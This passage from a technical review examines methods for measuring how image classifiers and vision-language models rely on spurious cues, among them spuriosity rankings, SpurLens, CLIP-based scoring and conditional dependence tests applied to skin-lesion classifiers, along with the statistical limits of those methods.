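People judged five features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and marked 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature as spurious. The spurious pairs covered 357 classes. The other classes have no ranking because no spurious cue showed up among the top five features of one network, but classifiers may still use spurious cues for them. Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet with a related technique and a stricter criterion, under which the cue must be enough to trigger the class without the object. They found 322 such features in 233 classes.

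Moayeri and colleagues then computed spurious gaps for 89 models of many kinds, using the k = 10 images at each end of every ranking. Accuracy was 10 to 30 points lower on the images without the cues. The mean correlation between models' class-by-class gaps was 0.69, so a class with a large gap in one model tended to have a large gap in the others. They inferred that a model's training data influence its bias far more than its training method does.

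The correlation supports only part of this inference, because it compares the pattern of gaps across classes and ignores their size. If one network has gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points in three classes and a differently trained network has gaps of 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is 1, even though changing the training method halved every gap.

The 89 models also shared twenty test images per class. If the ten low-ranked images of some class show small or badly lit objects, every model will do worse on them, and their gaps will agree even if no model relies on the cue. A better test would compute one model's gaps on half of the held-out images and the other model's gaps on the other half. Any remaining agreement could not come from particular images, although it could still come from a difference in difficulty correlated with the cue.

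Other evidence suggests that both data and method matter. Neuhaus and colleagues report that pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, lowers reliance on spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues got widely varying worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by changing only the training settings, which suggests that method has a large effect, though worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance.

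*From What to How* (2025) studies CLIP, which can classify an image by matching it to class names. Used this way, CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers trained on its image features, but it was worse at handling ambiguous names such as "crane". Both methods use the same image features, so the difference arises in the final step. But the linear classifiers also learned from labelled images that the text matching never used, so the comparison changes both the data and the method.

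Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, compared Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, with simple classifiers trained on the output of its vision component alone, for 15 ImageNet classes. The average gap was 8.2 points for the classifiers and 5.8 for the full model on the same rankings. If the visual features determined which classes had large gaps, the two sets of gaps should have agreed closely, but their correlation across classes was only 0.25, or 0.48 on ranks. Fifteen classes are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern evidently depends on more than the visual features. The classifiers' gap also shrank as their training set grew. Data probably strongly influence which classes have large gaps, while both data and method affect how large the gaps are.

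### Negative gaps

Moayeri and colleagues found a negative gap in 15.7% of classes, meaning that the models did better on images with less of the cue. The class "car wheel" had a gap of −54.2 points.

One cause is that a picture can contain several objects while ImageNet gives it a single label. A picture labelled "car wheel" may show most of a car, and ImageNet has separate classes for kinds of car, such as "sports car". If the classifier predicts "sports car", the prediction fits the picture but counts as an error. This happens more often when more of the car is visible, so accuracy falls as the cue gets stronger. The fall doesn't mean the classifier recognises wheels better without cars around them.

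Negative gaps can also come from real reliance. Neuhaus and colleagues describe cues that two classes share, such as a jet of water, which appears with both fireboats and fountains. If the cue appears more often with one of the classes in training, the classifier associates it with that class and mistakes examples of the other class for it. They show pictures of bees on a bird feeder that ImageNet models classify as "hummingbird". Ranking bee images by how strongly a feeder is present would therefore give a negative gap. If the gap is +20 points for hummingbirds and −20 for bees, the mean gap is zero even though the classifier relies on feeders in both classes.

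Label errors can push the gap in either direction. Suppose four of the ten highest-ranked "car wheel" images show a car with no visible wheel. A perfect classifier then gets 6 of 10 right at the top and 10 of 10 at the bottom, a gap of −40 points. Errors at the bottom raise the gap, and they may be common there. An unrelated picture mislabeled "hummingbird" probably contains no feeder, so it will rank near the bottom and look like a failure caused by the missing cue.

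Looking at the images at both ends of the ranking will uncover most of these cases, since there are only twenty per class. For pictures of several objects, it also helps to ask the model "Is there a car wheel in the image?" or to accept any answer that names an object in the picture, so that the model doesn't have to choose between the car and the wheel.

### Searching among training images, measuring on held-out ones

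ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class but only 50 validation images. If one picture in a hundred lacks the usual cue, a class will have about 13 such pictures in the training set and often none in the validation set. Ranking the training images is therefore the better way to find rare cases. Moayeri and colleagues also used the ranking to repair classifiers by retraining the last layer on images that ranked low for spurious cues.

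Like the caption-based score, the gap is misleading when computed from accuracy on those same training images. A network that has memorised its training images gets nearly all of them right with or without the cue, so its gap would be close to zero even if it relied heavily on the cue in new images.

To keep rare images for measurement, Hosseini and colleagues set aside the 100 images of highest and the 100 of lowest spuriosity in each class before training their simple classifiers, then computed the gap on these images. Because the classifiers were not trained on the images without the cue, they may rely on it more than classifiers trained on the full set would. The method therefore measures the reliance of those classifiers accurately, but not that of a classifier already trained on the full set.

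A small held-out set causes a different problem if the cue is very common. Suppose 45 of 50 validation images of a class contain the cue. The ten lowest-ranked images include five with it. The toy classifier's accuracy is 0.92 with a helpful background and 0.72 with a misleading one, so the bottom ten would score 0.82 on average. The gap between the top ten and bottom ten would be 0.10, half the true reliance. Gaps from ten images are also noisy, since one image changes the accuracy of either group by ten points.

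Photographs in which a common cue misleads can be scarce in a test set built for another purpose. *CueClash* (2026) tests models on which of two marked objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. The object whose box sits lower in the frame is usually nearer, so a model could answer from position alone. This cue was wrong in only 88 of 600 photographs (15%), but those 88 accounted for 60% to 82% of leading models' errors. The models were 10 to 22 points less accurate when the cue misled. These effects were hard to see from overall accuracy.

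### Ranking by a cue named in words

The original method works only if one of a network's features happens to match the attribute. Models that link images and text remove this restriction, because they can score an image against any phrase. CLIP turns an image I into a list of numbers e(I) and a text T into another list e(T), and its developers trained it so that matching images and texts get similar lists. *Clarify* (2024) uses the cosine similarity between them to judge how well a picture fits a description of a spurious attribute:

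similarity(I, T) = e(I) · e(T) / ( |e(I)| × |e(T)| )

A few lines of code can rank waterbird images by how strongly water is present, without labels for that attribute. The code computes each image's similarity to a phrase such as "a bird on water" and sorts the images by that score.

The similarity score compares the whole picture with the whole phrase, so it can reflect the wrong part of either. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) split pictures into small patches and compared each patch with a general text prompt. In every group of Waterbirds and UrbanCars (car pictures with planted background cues), background patches matched the text better than object patches. A high score is therefore weak evidence about which part of the picture matches the phrase.

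An image's similarity to a prompt also depends on how typical and clear the image is. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) ranked images by their similarity to "a photo of [class]" and tested a classifier on the 100 best matches. For most classes, though not skis, the classifier did much better on these than on the comparison images. If "a bird on water" also favours clear, well-framed birds, the top-ranked images will be easier to recognise, and the accuracy gap will overstate how much the classifier relies on water.

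We can reduce this effect by subtracting the similarity to a phrase that leaves out the cue. Suppose a large gull on sand scores 0.29 for "a gull by the sea" and 0.30 for "a gull", while a distant gull over the sea scores 0.26 and 0.22. The raw scores rank the gull on sand higher for sea, but the differences, −0.01 and +0.04, rank the two images correctly. A manual check is still worthwhile. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a person inspects images from the 80 best matches for a description and keeps up to the first 40 that fit it.

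An open-vocabulary detector takes a word, such as "feeder", and returns boxes around the places where it finds one, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Unlike image-text similarity, this ties each score to a region that a person can inspect. It works for objects and visible surfaces but not for attributes such as lighting or age, which have no location to put a box around.

### SpurLens and multimodal models

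Hosseini and colleagues built an automatic pipeline around such a detector and used it on vision-language models. For each object, GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear in the same pictures, and a series of filtering questions removes those that are part of the object or hard to detect. The detector, OWLv2, then searches every image for each remaining cue. An image's score for a cue is the highest confidence among the boxes detected for that cue, or zero if there are none.

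The pipeline takes the K highest-scoring and K lowest-scoring images that contain the object and asks the model, in three different wordings, whether it sees the object. The spurious gap is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two groups. For example, Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. If an object has several cues, the pipeline reports the one with the largest gap.

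Picking the largest gap creates a bias, because even random rankings produce different gaps by chance. To estimate this bias, Hosseini and colleagues generated 16 random rankings per class and took the largest gap among them. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the results. The table shows the results in percentage points on two image collections, HardImageNet (15 classes with strong spurious cues, K = 50) and COCO (79 everyday objects, K = 100). For HardImageNet, it also includes the gap from an earlier ranking based on neural features.

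| Model | HardImageNet, detector | HardImageNet, neural features | HardImageNet, random | COCO, detector | COCO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

The COCO gaps are well above chance. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy falls by 20.4 points, from 88.0% to 67.6%. But a good part of each gap could come from choosing the largest of many, and for Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet the gap of 5.9 points is barely above the 5.3 from random rankings. This random baseline may also be too low, because it takes the best of 16 rankings, while the pipeline can choose from more than 16 cues if enough survive the filters.

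The neural-feature ranking gives only one ranking per class to test, so its expected gap under pure chance is zero. GPT-4o-mini's 6.3-point gap on this ranking is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference than it looks next to the 9.1 in the random column. The expected gap under chance is also zero for a researcher who names the attribute in advance. A researcher who wants to search for the cue first can choose it on half of the images and measure the gap on the other half.

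The gaps also fell as K grew and levelled off at about 60, as we would expect when the extremes include less extreme images. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to compare models directly. The table shows one reason, which is that the pipeline can pick a different cue for each model.

They also ran the test on pictures without the object. On a subset of ImageNet, GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in 5.2% of the pictures with the strongest cue and in 0.2% of those with the weakest. For LLaVA the figures were 18.4% and 1.0%. Neuhaus and colleagues had earlier built Spurious ImageNet, a collection of web pictures that contain the cue but not the object, such as a feeder with no bird. Tests of this kind remove one problem with the ordinary gap, because an object that is in none of the pictures can't be easier to see in some than in others.

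### Whether the ranking isolates the cue

The spurious gap measures reliance only if the proxy detects the named cue and the images at the two ends of the ranking differ in no other way that affects the classifier.

For the detector, people can check whether it finds the cue. Hosseini and colleagues asked annotators to look at the top ten and bottom ten images for 20 COCO classes. They agreed with the detector on 89% of the top images and 96% of the bottom ones. With errors at this rate, the toy classifier's gap would be

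0.20 × (0.89 − 0.04) = 0.17

instead of 0.20, so detection errors alone make the gap slightly too small. In a separate check, people labelled the cue in the images for 20 pairs of object and cue. The gaps from their labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the gaps from the detector. This is strong support for the detector, but both sets of gaps would be wrong in the same way if pictures with the cue also differ in other respects.

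Images that rank high for a cue usually differ from low-ranked images in other ways too. Pictures with bird feeders probably also contain gardens, and the birds in them are often close to the camera and in full view. If a classifier relies on garden foliage, ranking images by feeders will make part of that reliance look like reliance on feeders. Even if it relies on neither, the feeder pictures may be easier to classify. Suppose the bird is large in 8 of the 10 highest-ranked images and in 2 of the 10 lowest, and a classifier that ignores feeders recognises 95% of large birds and 65% of small ones. Its accuracy is 89% on the top 10 images and 71% on the bottom 10, a gap of 18 percentage points that comes entirely from bird size.

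Comparing large birds only with large birds, and small with small, brings this gap to zero. The detector can supply the size of the bird's box, so the correction needs no extra labelling. *Corner Cases* (2025) takes a more controlled approach, building test pictures of a fixed size in which the size of the object varies. It chooses the backgrounds separately from the objects, which separates size from background by design, though the pictures are composites.

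Some automatic rankings mix how strongly a cue is present with how hard the image is to classify. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) rank images by the order in which a network learns them, assuming that those learned last contain the fewest spurious cues. This needs no labels, and they report that training with the ranking improved results by an average of 10% on UrbanCars and CelebA. The ranking would be misleading as a measuring tool, because images are placed at the low end for being hard, so almost any classifier would do worse on them and show a positive gap.

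Azizmalayeri, Abbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Rankings for Free*, rank images by how easily a detector finds the target object. A clearly visible sloth gets low spuriosity, and one half hidden among trees gets high spuriosity. This probably biases the gap the other way, because the low-spuriosity images are easy. A classifier that relies heavily on trees could then have a gap of zero. Both rankings serve to select images for retraining, where mixing cue and difficulty may do little harm, but neither measures a named attribute.

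The low-ranked pictures of hummingbirds have no feeder, but they needn't contain anything that suggests another class. In Waterbirds, however, an image without water always shows land, which misleadingly suggests the wrong class for a gull. A spurious gap measured on ordinary photographs therefore corresponds more closely to removing the background than to swapping it.

### Natural images compared with edited ones

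Natural images are unedited, so a drop in accuracy can't come from blurred feathers or a failed edit. Hosseini and colleagues removed the object from HardImageNet pictures by deleting the corresponding part of the model's input, and Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of the pictures with strong cues and 37.2% of those with weak ones. On natural ImageNet pictures without the object, the rates were 12.1% and 0.5%. The two sets contain different pictures, and scenes that used to contain the object probably have stronger cues, but Hosseini and colleagues think the unfamiliar form of the altered input also raised the rates.

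The result also depended on how they removed the object. When they painted it black instead, Qwen2-VL's gap rose from 13.0 to 17.4 points and Llama's from 11.1 to 16.7, while LLaVA's fell from 11.1 to 9.2. Measuring the gap on natural images doesn't require choosing an editing method.

Natural images also show the cue in the combinations and strengths found in real pictures, and a ranking can easily use thousands of them. But other features of the images vary along with the cue. If a classifier has a large spurious gap, a sensible next step is to edit only the cue out of the high-ranked images. If accuracy drops by about as much as the gap, the cue itself is probably responsible. If it drops much less, and the edits worked, most of the gap probably comes from features that tend to appear with the cue or from the high-ranked images being easier to classify.

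## Testing whether predictions depend on the attribute within a class

A test of conditional dependence checks whether the classifier's output varies with the attribute among images of the same true class. It uses every labelled image, whereas a spurious gap uses only the images at the two ends of a ranking. The test requires only the true class, the attribute and the output for each image, so it works without edited images or access to the network's internals.

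### The causal argument

*Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) proposed the method partly for attributes that nobody can edit without changing others, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion. Making a symmetric lesion asymmetric also changes its area, border and average colour, and there are infinitely many ways to do it, each with its own side effects.

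They describe classification as a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A helps determine B. The true class determines what a picture looks like, so it has arrows to the tested attribute, X, and to the picture's other features. It also shapes the training set, which determines the network's weights. The weights and some of the picture's features determine the prediction, P. The only unknown is whether X has an arrow to P.

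The test uses Reichenbach's common cause principle, which says that if two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The prediction P can't cause the attribute X, because the network computes P after the picture exists. The true class can cause both, since waterbirds tend to be on water and also look like waterbirds. Comparing only images of the same class removes this explanation. If X and P are still dependent, the only explanation left in the causal graph is that the classifier uses X.

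For example, when the training correlation holds, most of the pictures that the classifier that always uses the bird labels "waterbird" have water in them. Among waterbirds, it returns "waterbird" for 90% of the pictures on either background. The toy classifier returns "waterbird" for 92% of the waterbirds on water and 72% of those on land, so its predictions still depend on the background within the class.

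### A network with a known answer

Reimers, Runge and Denzler checked the argument on a network small enough to inspect. Its task was to tell boxes from crosses in pictures with random noise added to every pixel. Seven small patterns appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the two apart. The network had a single filter of six weights, so it could use only one pattern, and it classified every test picture correctly.

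For each of the seven patterns, they computed how strongly it was present in each picture and compared this with the network's output. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the output, with an r² (the share of the output's variation explained by a straight line fitted to the pattern's strength) between 0.978 and 1.000. Within a class, only the pattern in the filter was still significantly related to the output. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a dependence at least this strong if there were none, rounded to 0.000, while the p-values for the other six patterns ranged from 0.384 to 0.980.

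The noise helps the method here. Within a class, a pattern is either always present or always absent, so its measured strength varies only because of the noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel. The strength of one pattern is therefore a poor predictor of the strength of another, which may not be true in photographs.

They also tested ML-GCN, a published network that recognises 80 kinds of object in photographs. The object's area mattered for 73 of them and its vertical position for 51. Its horizontal position mattered for 10, even though training had randomly mirrored the pictures. Area did not seem to matter for toasters and hairdryers, which they suggest the network may recognise from their surroundings. But fewer than 75 images show either object, compared with an average of 1,267 per object, so the test may simply have missed the effect. It may also have missed an effect in a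 network that distinguishes two species of sparrow. It found no dependence on the markings that separate the species, but it used only 120 pictures.

### Three tests

The argument doesn't include a method for testing dependence. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) used three tests that miss different kinds of dependence.

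Partial correlation subtracts each class's average from both the attribute and the output, then computes r² between the remainders. Suppose two waterbird photographs are 90% and 50% water and get "waterbird" scores of 0.95 and 0.75. Two landbird photographs are 30% and 10% water, and both score 0.20. After subtraction, the water values are +20, −20, +10 and −10 points and the scores are +0.10, −0.10, 0 and 0, which gives an r² of 0.8. The test misses relationships that aren't straight lines, such as a score that is highest when half the picture is water.

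The fast conditional independence test (FCIT) trains decision trees to predict one variable from the class and checks whether adding the other variable improves the prediction. Decision trees can capture nonlinear relationships, but Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* that tests based on prediction often examine only part of the distribution, such as the average. A test that examines only the average could miss an attribute that makes the output more variable without shifting its average.

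The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also starts from the remainders. It computes how similar each pair of images is in the attribute and, separately, in the output:

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (m − 1)²

Here m is the number of images, K and L are tables of how similar each pair of images is in attribute and in output, H subtracts the averages, and the trace is the sum of a table's diagonal. HSIC is large if images with similar attribute values tend to have similar outputs. With a suitable measure of similarity, it can detect any form of dependence, but the researcher chooses how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the result depends on that choice. The tables grow with the square of the number of images, so Reimers, Penzel and colleagues ran this test on a random sample of 1,000.

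For partial correlation and HSIC, they set the significance threshold by shuffling, as in the permutation test for gradual edits. They randomly reassigned the outputs to images a thousand times and counted a dependence as significant if the original value exceeded 99% of the values from the shuffles.

This threshold can be too low if the shuffling mixes classes. Suppose nevi (harmless moles) all have similar shapes and scores, while melanomas vary widely in both, and shape and score are unrelated within each class. Subtracting the class averages leaves large remainders in shape and score only for melanomas, so the two sets of remainders are dependent. Shuffling across classes destroys this link, and HSIC can then report a dependence that doesn't exist within either class. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives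 a general example of this error. Shuffling outputs only among images of the same class avoids the error.

### Skin-lesion classifiers

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues applied the tests to 23 outputs of skin-lesion classifiers. Nine melanoma scores and six scores for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, came from networks trained with the same published scheme. The other eight were the class scores of an ensemble trained on three image collections. For most attributes they used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images. They counted an attribute as used if at least two of the three tests were significant at the 1% level.

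They first tested four control attributes that should matter little or not at all: the angle of the lesion, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. They then tested the four parts of the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under magnification). The last four attributes were possible sources of bias. The table gives the number of significant outputs out of 23, counted from their detailed results.

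| Attribute | Partial correlation | FCIT | HSIC | At least two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle (control) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random symmetry (control) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Image number (control) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Digit resemblance (control) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Asymmetry | 9 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Border | 13 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Colour | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 4 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
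| Age | 20 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Sex | 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 11 | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Colourful patches | 15 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

The paper's text reports that the majority vote flagged a control in 2 of 92 cases, both for the image number, but the detailed results show a third case, for random symmetry in the ensemble's score for vascular lesions. HSIC alone flagged controls in 12 of 92 cases (13%), although a test at the 1% level should produce about one false alarm.

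Some of these detections may be correct, because some of the controls carry information about the image. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers in the archive, so the number partly indicates an image's source, and a classifier can pick up differences between cameras or hospitals. Both majority detections of the image number came from the ensemble. Random symmetry is related to the lesion's real asymmetry, which the melanoma networks appeared to use, and four of the five HSIC detections of random symmetry were for those networks. The angle, the only control with no information about the lesion, produced no detections.

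Shuffling across classes could explain some of the rest. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues describe shuffling all values and don't mention shuffling within each class. For dermoscopic structures, HSIC gave 20 detections and partial correlation gave 4. They attribute this to many structures making a lesion harder to classify without favouring any class. The same pattern could arise if classes with more varied structures also had more varied scores. HSIC's sensitivity to this depends on the choice of similarity measure, so we can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

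The majority vote protects against the errors of a single test, but the tests are not independent, because two of them use the same remainders. The 23 outputs also seem to come from only seven trained systems, since many differ only in how they combine predictions for several altered copies of an image. The result for colourful patches, 22 of 23, is therefore weaker evidence about classifiers in general than it would be if the outputs came from 23 separately trained systems.

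The results also depend on the data and the test. In the 2020 study, Reimers, Runge and Denzler examined the same published melanoma and keratosis classifier with a different test on a different set of images. They found that symmetry mattered for keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632). In the 2021 study, by contrast, all nine melanoma outputs and none of the six keratosis outputs depended on asymmetry.

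### Significance is not an amount

The p-value measures how strong the evidence for a dependence is, not how much the classifier relies on the attribute. With 10,015 images, a correlation of about 0.026 is significant at the 1% level, so an attribute that accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in the output (r² ≈ 0.0007) can count as "used". With the 120 sparrow pictures, the correlation would have to reach about 0.18 to be significant even at the 5% level.

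Counting significant results has the same problem. Reimers, Runge and Denzler compared ML-GCN with another network, SRN, on the same photographs. Vertical position had a significant effect for 51 kinds of object in ML-GCN and 54 in SRN, and they took this and similar counts as a reason to prefer ML-GCN. But ML-GCN could have fewer significant results and still depend more on position for each of those kinds of object.

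Within-class r² is more informative because it measures the size of the dependence. For an attribute that is either present or absent, the group gap within a class, meaning the difference in accuracy between its aligned and conflicting images, is easier to interpret. With two classes, the prediction is independent of the attribute within a class exactly when this gap is zero. A test of conditional dependence on such data therefore checks whether the gap is zero in each class, so it shares the group gap's weaknesses. If conflicting birds are harder to recognise, the test will detect a dependence given enough images, even for a classifier that ignores the background.

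### Attributes that go together

The causal argument fails in this case because its graph divides a picture into only the tested attribute and features independent of it. If plants often half hide birds on land, visibility depends on the background within a class, and the graph omits it. Something other than the class, such as where the bird was when the photographer found it, causes both the background and the visibility, and the visibility affects the prediction. The common cause principle is still correct, but comparing images of the same class removes only one common cause, the class itself.

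Reimers, Penzel and colleagues acknowledge that semantic features "are not orthogonal." For example, the length of a lesion's border also contains information about its area, so the researcher has to decide which information belongs to the attribute. The earlier paper explains that the method can't distinguish an attribute from any reversible transformation of it, and that it flags an attribute that merely contains a relevant one.

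This makes the finding for age hard to interpret. Ages come from the records that accompany the images, and the classifiers receive only pixels. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues suggest that a classifier could estimate age from body hair, for example. But if melanomas in older patients tend to be larger, a classifier that considers only size, which may be medically reasonable, would score them higher than younger patients' melanomas, and the test would indicate that it uses age. A positive result may therefore mean only that the classifier uses something associated with age.

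Skin colour has a similar problem, because the study measured it from a 10-by-10-pixel square in the image's top left corner. Differences in lighting would affect that square too.

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues report in their supplement that the colourful patches occur only in images of harmless moles in children. None of the melanoma images has a patch, so all of the evidence comes from comparing harmless lesions with and without patches. The images with patches come from a study of children, so a classifier that recognised children's skin or that study's camera could be mistaken for one that uses patches. Penzel and Denzler changed the answers of similar networks by blending patches into melanomas, which is separate evidence that patches themselves can matter.

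### Why labels and predictions cannot identify reliance

The problem affects every metric that uses only the true class, the attribute and the prediction. Suppose that in some collection of photographs, every bird on water floats with its legs hidden, and every bird on land stands with its legs visible. The water classifier is the toy classifier, which uses the background on 20% of images. The leg classifier is identical except that on those images it answers "waterbird" if the legs are hidden and "landbird" if they are visible.

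In every photograph the legs and the water agree, so the two classifiers give the same answer to every photograph. For any class y, attribute value a and label p,

P(class = y, attribute = a, water classifier answers p) = P(class = y, attribute = a, leg classifier answers p)

These probabilities make up the joint table of class, attribute and prediction, and any metric computed from it has the same value for both classifiers. But if we changed the water and left the bird alone, the water classifier would change its answer on 20% of images and the leg classifier on none. Their reliance on water therefore differs (0.20 and 0), so no metric computed from the joint table can identify it.

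The table below shows how many of the 100 images in each group the classifiers label "waterbird", before and after the background is changed from water to land or land to water, with the bird left unchanged.

| Group | Water classifier, original | Leg classifier, original | Water classifier, swapped | Leg classifier, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 92 | 92 | 72 | 92 |
| Waterbirds on land | 72 | 72 | 92 | 72 |
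| Landbirds on water | 28 | 28 | 8 | 28 |
| Landbirds on land | 8 | 8 | 28 | 8 |

The proof covers worst-group accuracy, the group gap, the spurious gap and all three tests. It also covers Kumar and colleagues' score, because dividing two identical accuracies by the same reference accuracy gives identical results. More photographs of the same kind don't help, because the problem is not sampling error.

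If the legs and the water agree in only 90% of the images in each group, the leg classifier has an accuracy of 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.72 = 0.90 on aligned images and 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.72 = 0.74 on conflicting ones. A classifier that uses the water on 16% of images and recognises the bird with 88.1% accuracy on the rest has the same two accuracies. The two classifiers again have the same joint table, although one has a reliance on water of 0.16 and the other has none.

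In fairness research, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equalized odds requires a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute, such as race, among people with the same true outcome, which is the same condition that Reimers, Runge and Denzler test. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, attribute and prediction, and they construct two different situations for which every oblivious criterion gives the same result.

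Hardt and colleagues compare two situations in which a lender wants to predict whether people will repay a loan and the protected attribute A is 1 or −1. In one, the best score is the sum of A and another feature, so it uses A directly. In the other, the best score is a single feature such as wealth, which is related to A and determines the chance of repayment. In both situations, the average score among people who repay is 2 for one group and 0 for the other, and the full joint distributions are identical. These situations are two different worlds, whereas the bird example has two classifiers in the same world. In both examples, telling the two apart requires causal knowledge from outside the table.

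The test can also miss reliance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that conditional independence alone puts no limit on how often changing the attribute would change the prediction. Suppose a classifier correctly labels half of the waterbirds shown on water and half of those shown on land, and the two groups of birds are alike. The classifier might ignore the background, in which case changing it would change none of the labels. Or it might label half of the birds "waterbird" only on water and the other half only on land, in which case changing the background would change every label. The test would detect no dependence in either case.

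High accuracy limits how many predictions can depend on the background. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of waterbirds on each background, and the birds on water and on land are alike, the 10% it misses on water could be entirely different birds from the 10% it misses on land. At most 20% of its labels could then depend on the background. This limit comes from the accuracy, not from the independence of predictions and background within the class.

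### Conditioning on more than the class

A researcher who suspects that the legs explain the dependence on water can label the legs too and compare only images with the same class and leg visibility. The leg classifier then shows no dependence on water, while the water classifier still does. This works only if some birds on water have visible legs or some birds on land have hidden ones. Otherwise, matched images never differ in whether the bird is on water, and the test can't find a dependence even for the water classifier.

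König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, study the same choice for classifiers of tabular data. They replace one column with random values that keep its usual relationship to a chosen set of other variables, and measure how much the classifier's loss rises. If the set contains a near-perfect substitute for the column, the random values will be close to the originals and the loss will hardly change, even if the classifier relies on the column. If the set is empty, the replacement creates unrealistic combinations of values, and the loss may rise partly because the classifier never saw such inputs in training.

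König and colleagues also prove that a column the classifier ignores always gets a score of zero. Conditional dependence tests lack this guarantee because they never change an input. Replacing "water" in a photograph would again require an image editor.

Adding variables can also create a false dependence. Suppose photographers rate a picture as "good" if the bird is large or on water. Among the good pictures, all the birds on land are large, while those on water may be any size. Among these pictures, a classifier that recognises large birds more easily would appear to depend on the background, even if size and background were unrelated overall. Researchers should therefore add variables that could influence both the attribute and the prediction, such as the photographer's distance, and avoid those that the attribute influences.

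Shah and Peters prove that conditioning is much harder when a variable is continuous, like a bird's size. Their result covers any test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the data, when the attribute and the prediction are independent given the continuous variable. Such a test has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence, however many images it uses. Intuitively, no two birds are exactly the same size, so no two images are exactly comparable, and tiny differences in size could in principle account for any pattern in the data.

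The theorem doesn't apply when the only conditioning variable is the class. With two classes, one can run an ordinary independence test within each class and combine the results. Shuffling within a class controls false alarms exactly. The same holds for other variables with few values, such as whether the legs are visible, if each combination of values has enough images.

Testing with continuous variables requires assumptions. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which predicts both the attribute and the output from the conditioning variable and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. It controls false alarms if the product of the two predictions' mean squared differences from the true conditional averages shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of images. It can miss a dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated overall.

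He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, argue that the theorem doesn't explain why popular tests fail so often. They attribute false alarms mainly to errors in estimating the averages. Suppose a researcher predicts the output from bird size with a straight line, but accuracy levels off for large birds. Part of the effect of size then remains in the prediction errors, and if birds on water tend to be larger, the test may wrongly detect an effect of the water.

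One could try to condition on the whole bird, so that only the background varies. The conditioning variable is then an image, and *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* (2024) explains that in this case it may not be enough to assume, as is usual, that similar values of the conditioning variable lead to similar distributions.

Simnacher and colleagues instead test whether an image is related to a numerical variable after accounting for other variables. They use a neural network to convert each image into a shorter list of numbers, then apply a conditional independence test to the list. They used this method on brain scans and personality traits from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and confirmed earlier findings of no relationship. Such a test could show that a classifier's inner layers encode water, but a researcher interested in reliance should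 test the output.

### Which independence an invariant classifier satisfies

Comparing images of the same class isn't always the right test, even when no other feature interferes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* derives the independence condition a classifier must satisfy if changing the attribute never changes its output, and shows that this condition depends on how the data arose.

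If the label causes the features, the output must be independent of the attribute within each class. Waterbirds is an example, because a bird's species determines its shape. If the features cause the label, and an unobserved factor influences both the label and the attribute, the output must instead be independent of the attribute across all images. This condition generally conflicts with independence within classes. If the features cause the label but the link between label and attribute comes only from how people selected the data, the output must again be independent of the attribute within each class, provided the link is purely spurious.

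For the case where features cause the label, the paper gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful. Suppose half of the reviews are for books, half are well written, and the two are unrelated. Readers find a review helpful if it is well written or if it is about a book. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative. A classifier that uses only the quality of the writing rates 50% of the positive reviews and 50% of the negative ones as helpful, so its output is independent of sentiment overall. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, every negative one is well written, compared with only half of the positive ones. A test within this class would therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier uses sentiment.

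The same could happen with images whose labels come from people's reactions to them. CelebA's "attractive" label is probably an example, since annotators judged the faces from the photographs.

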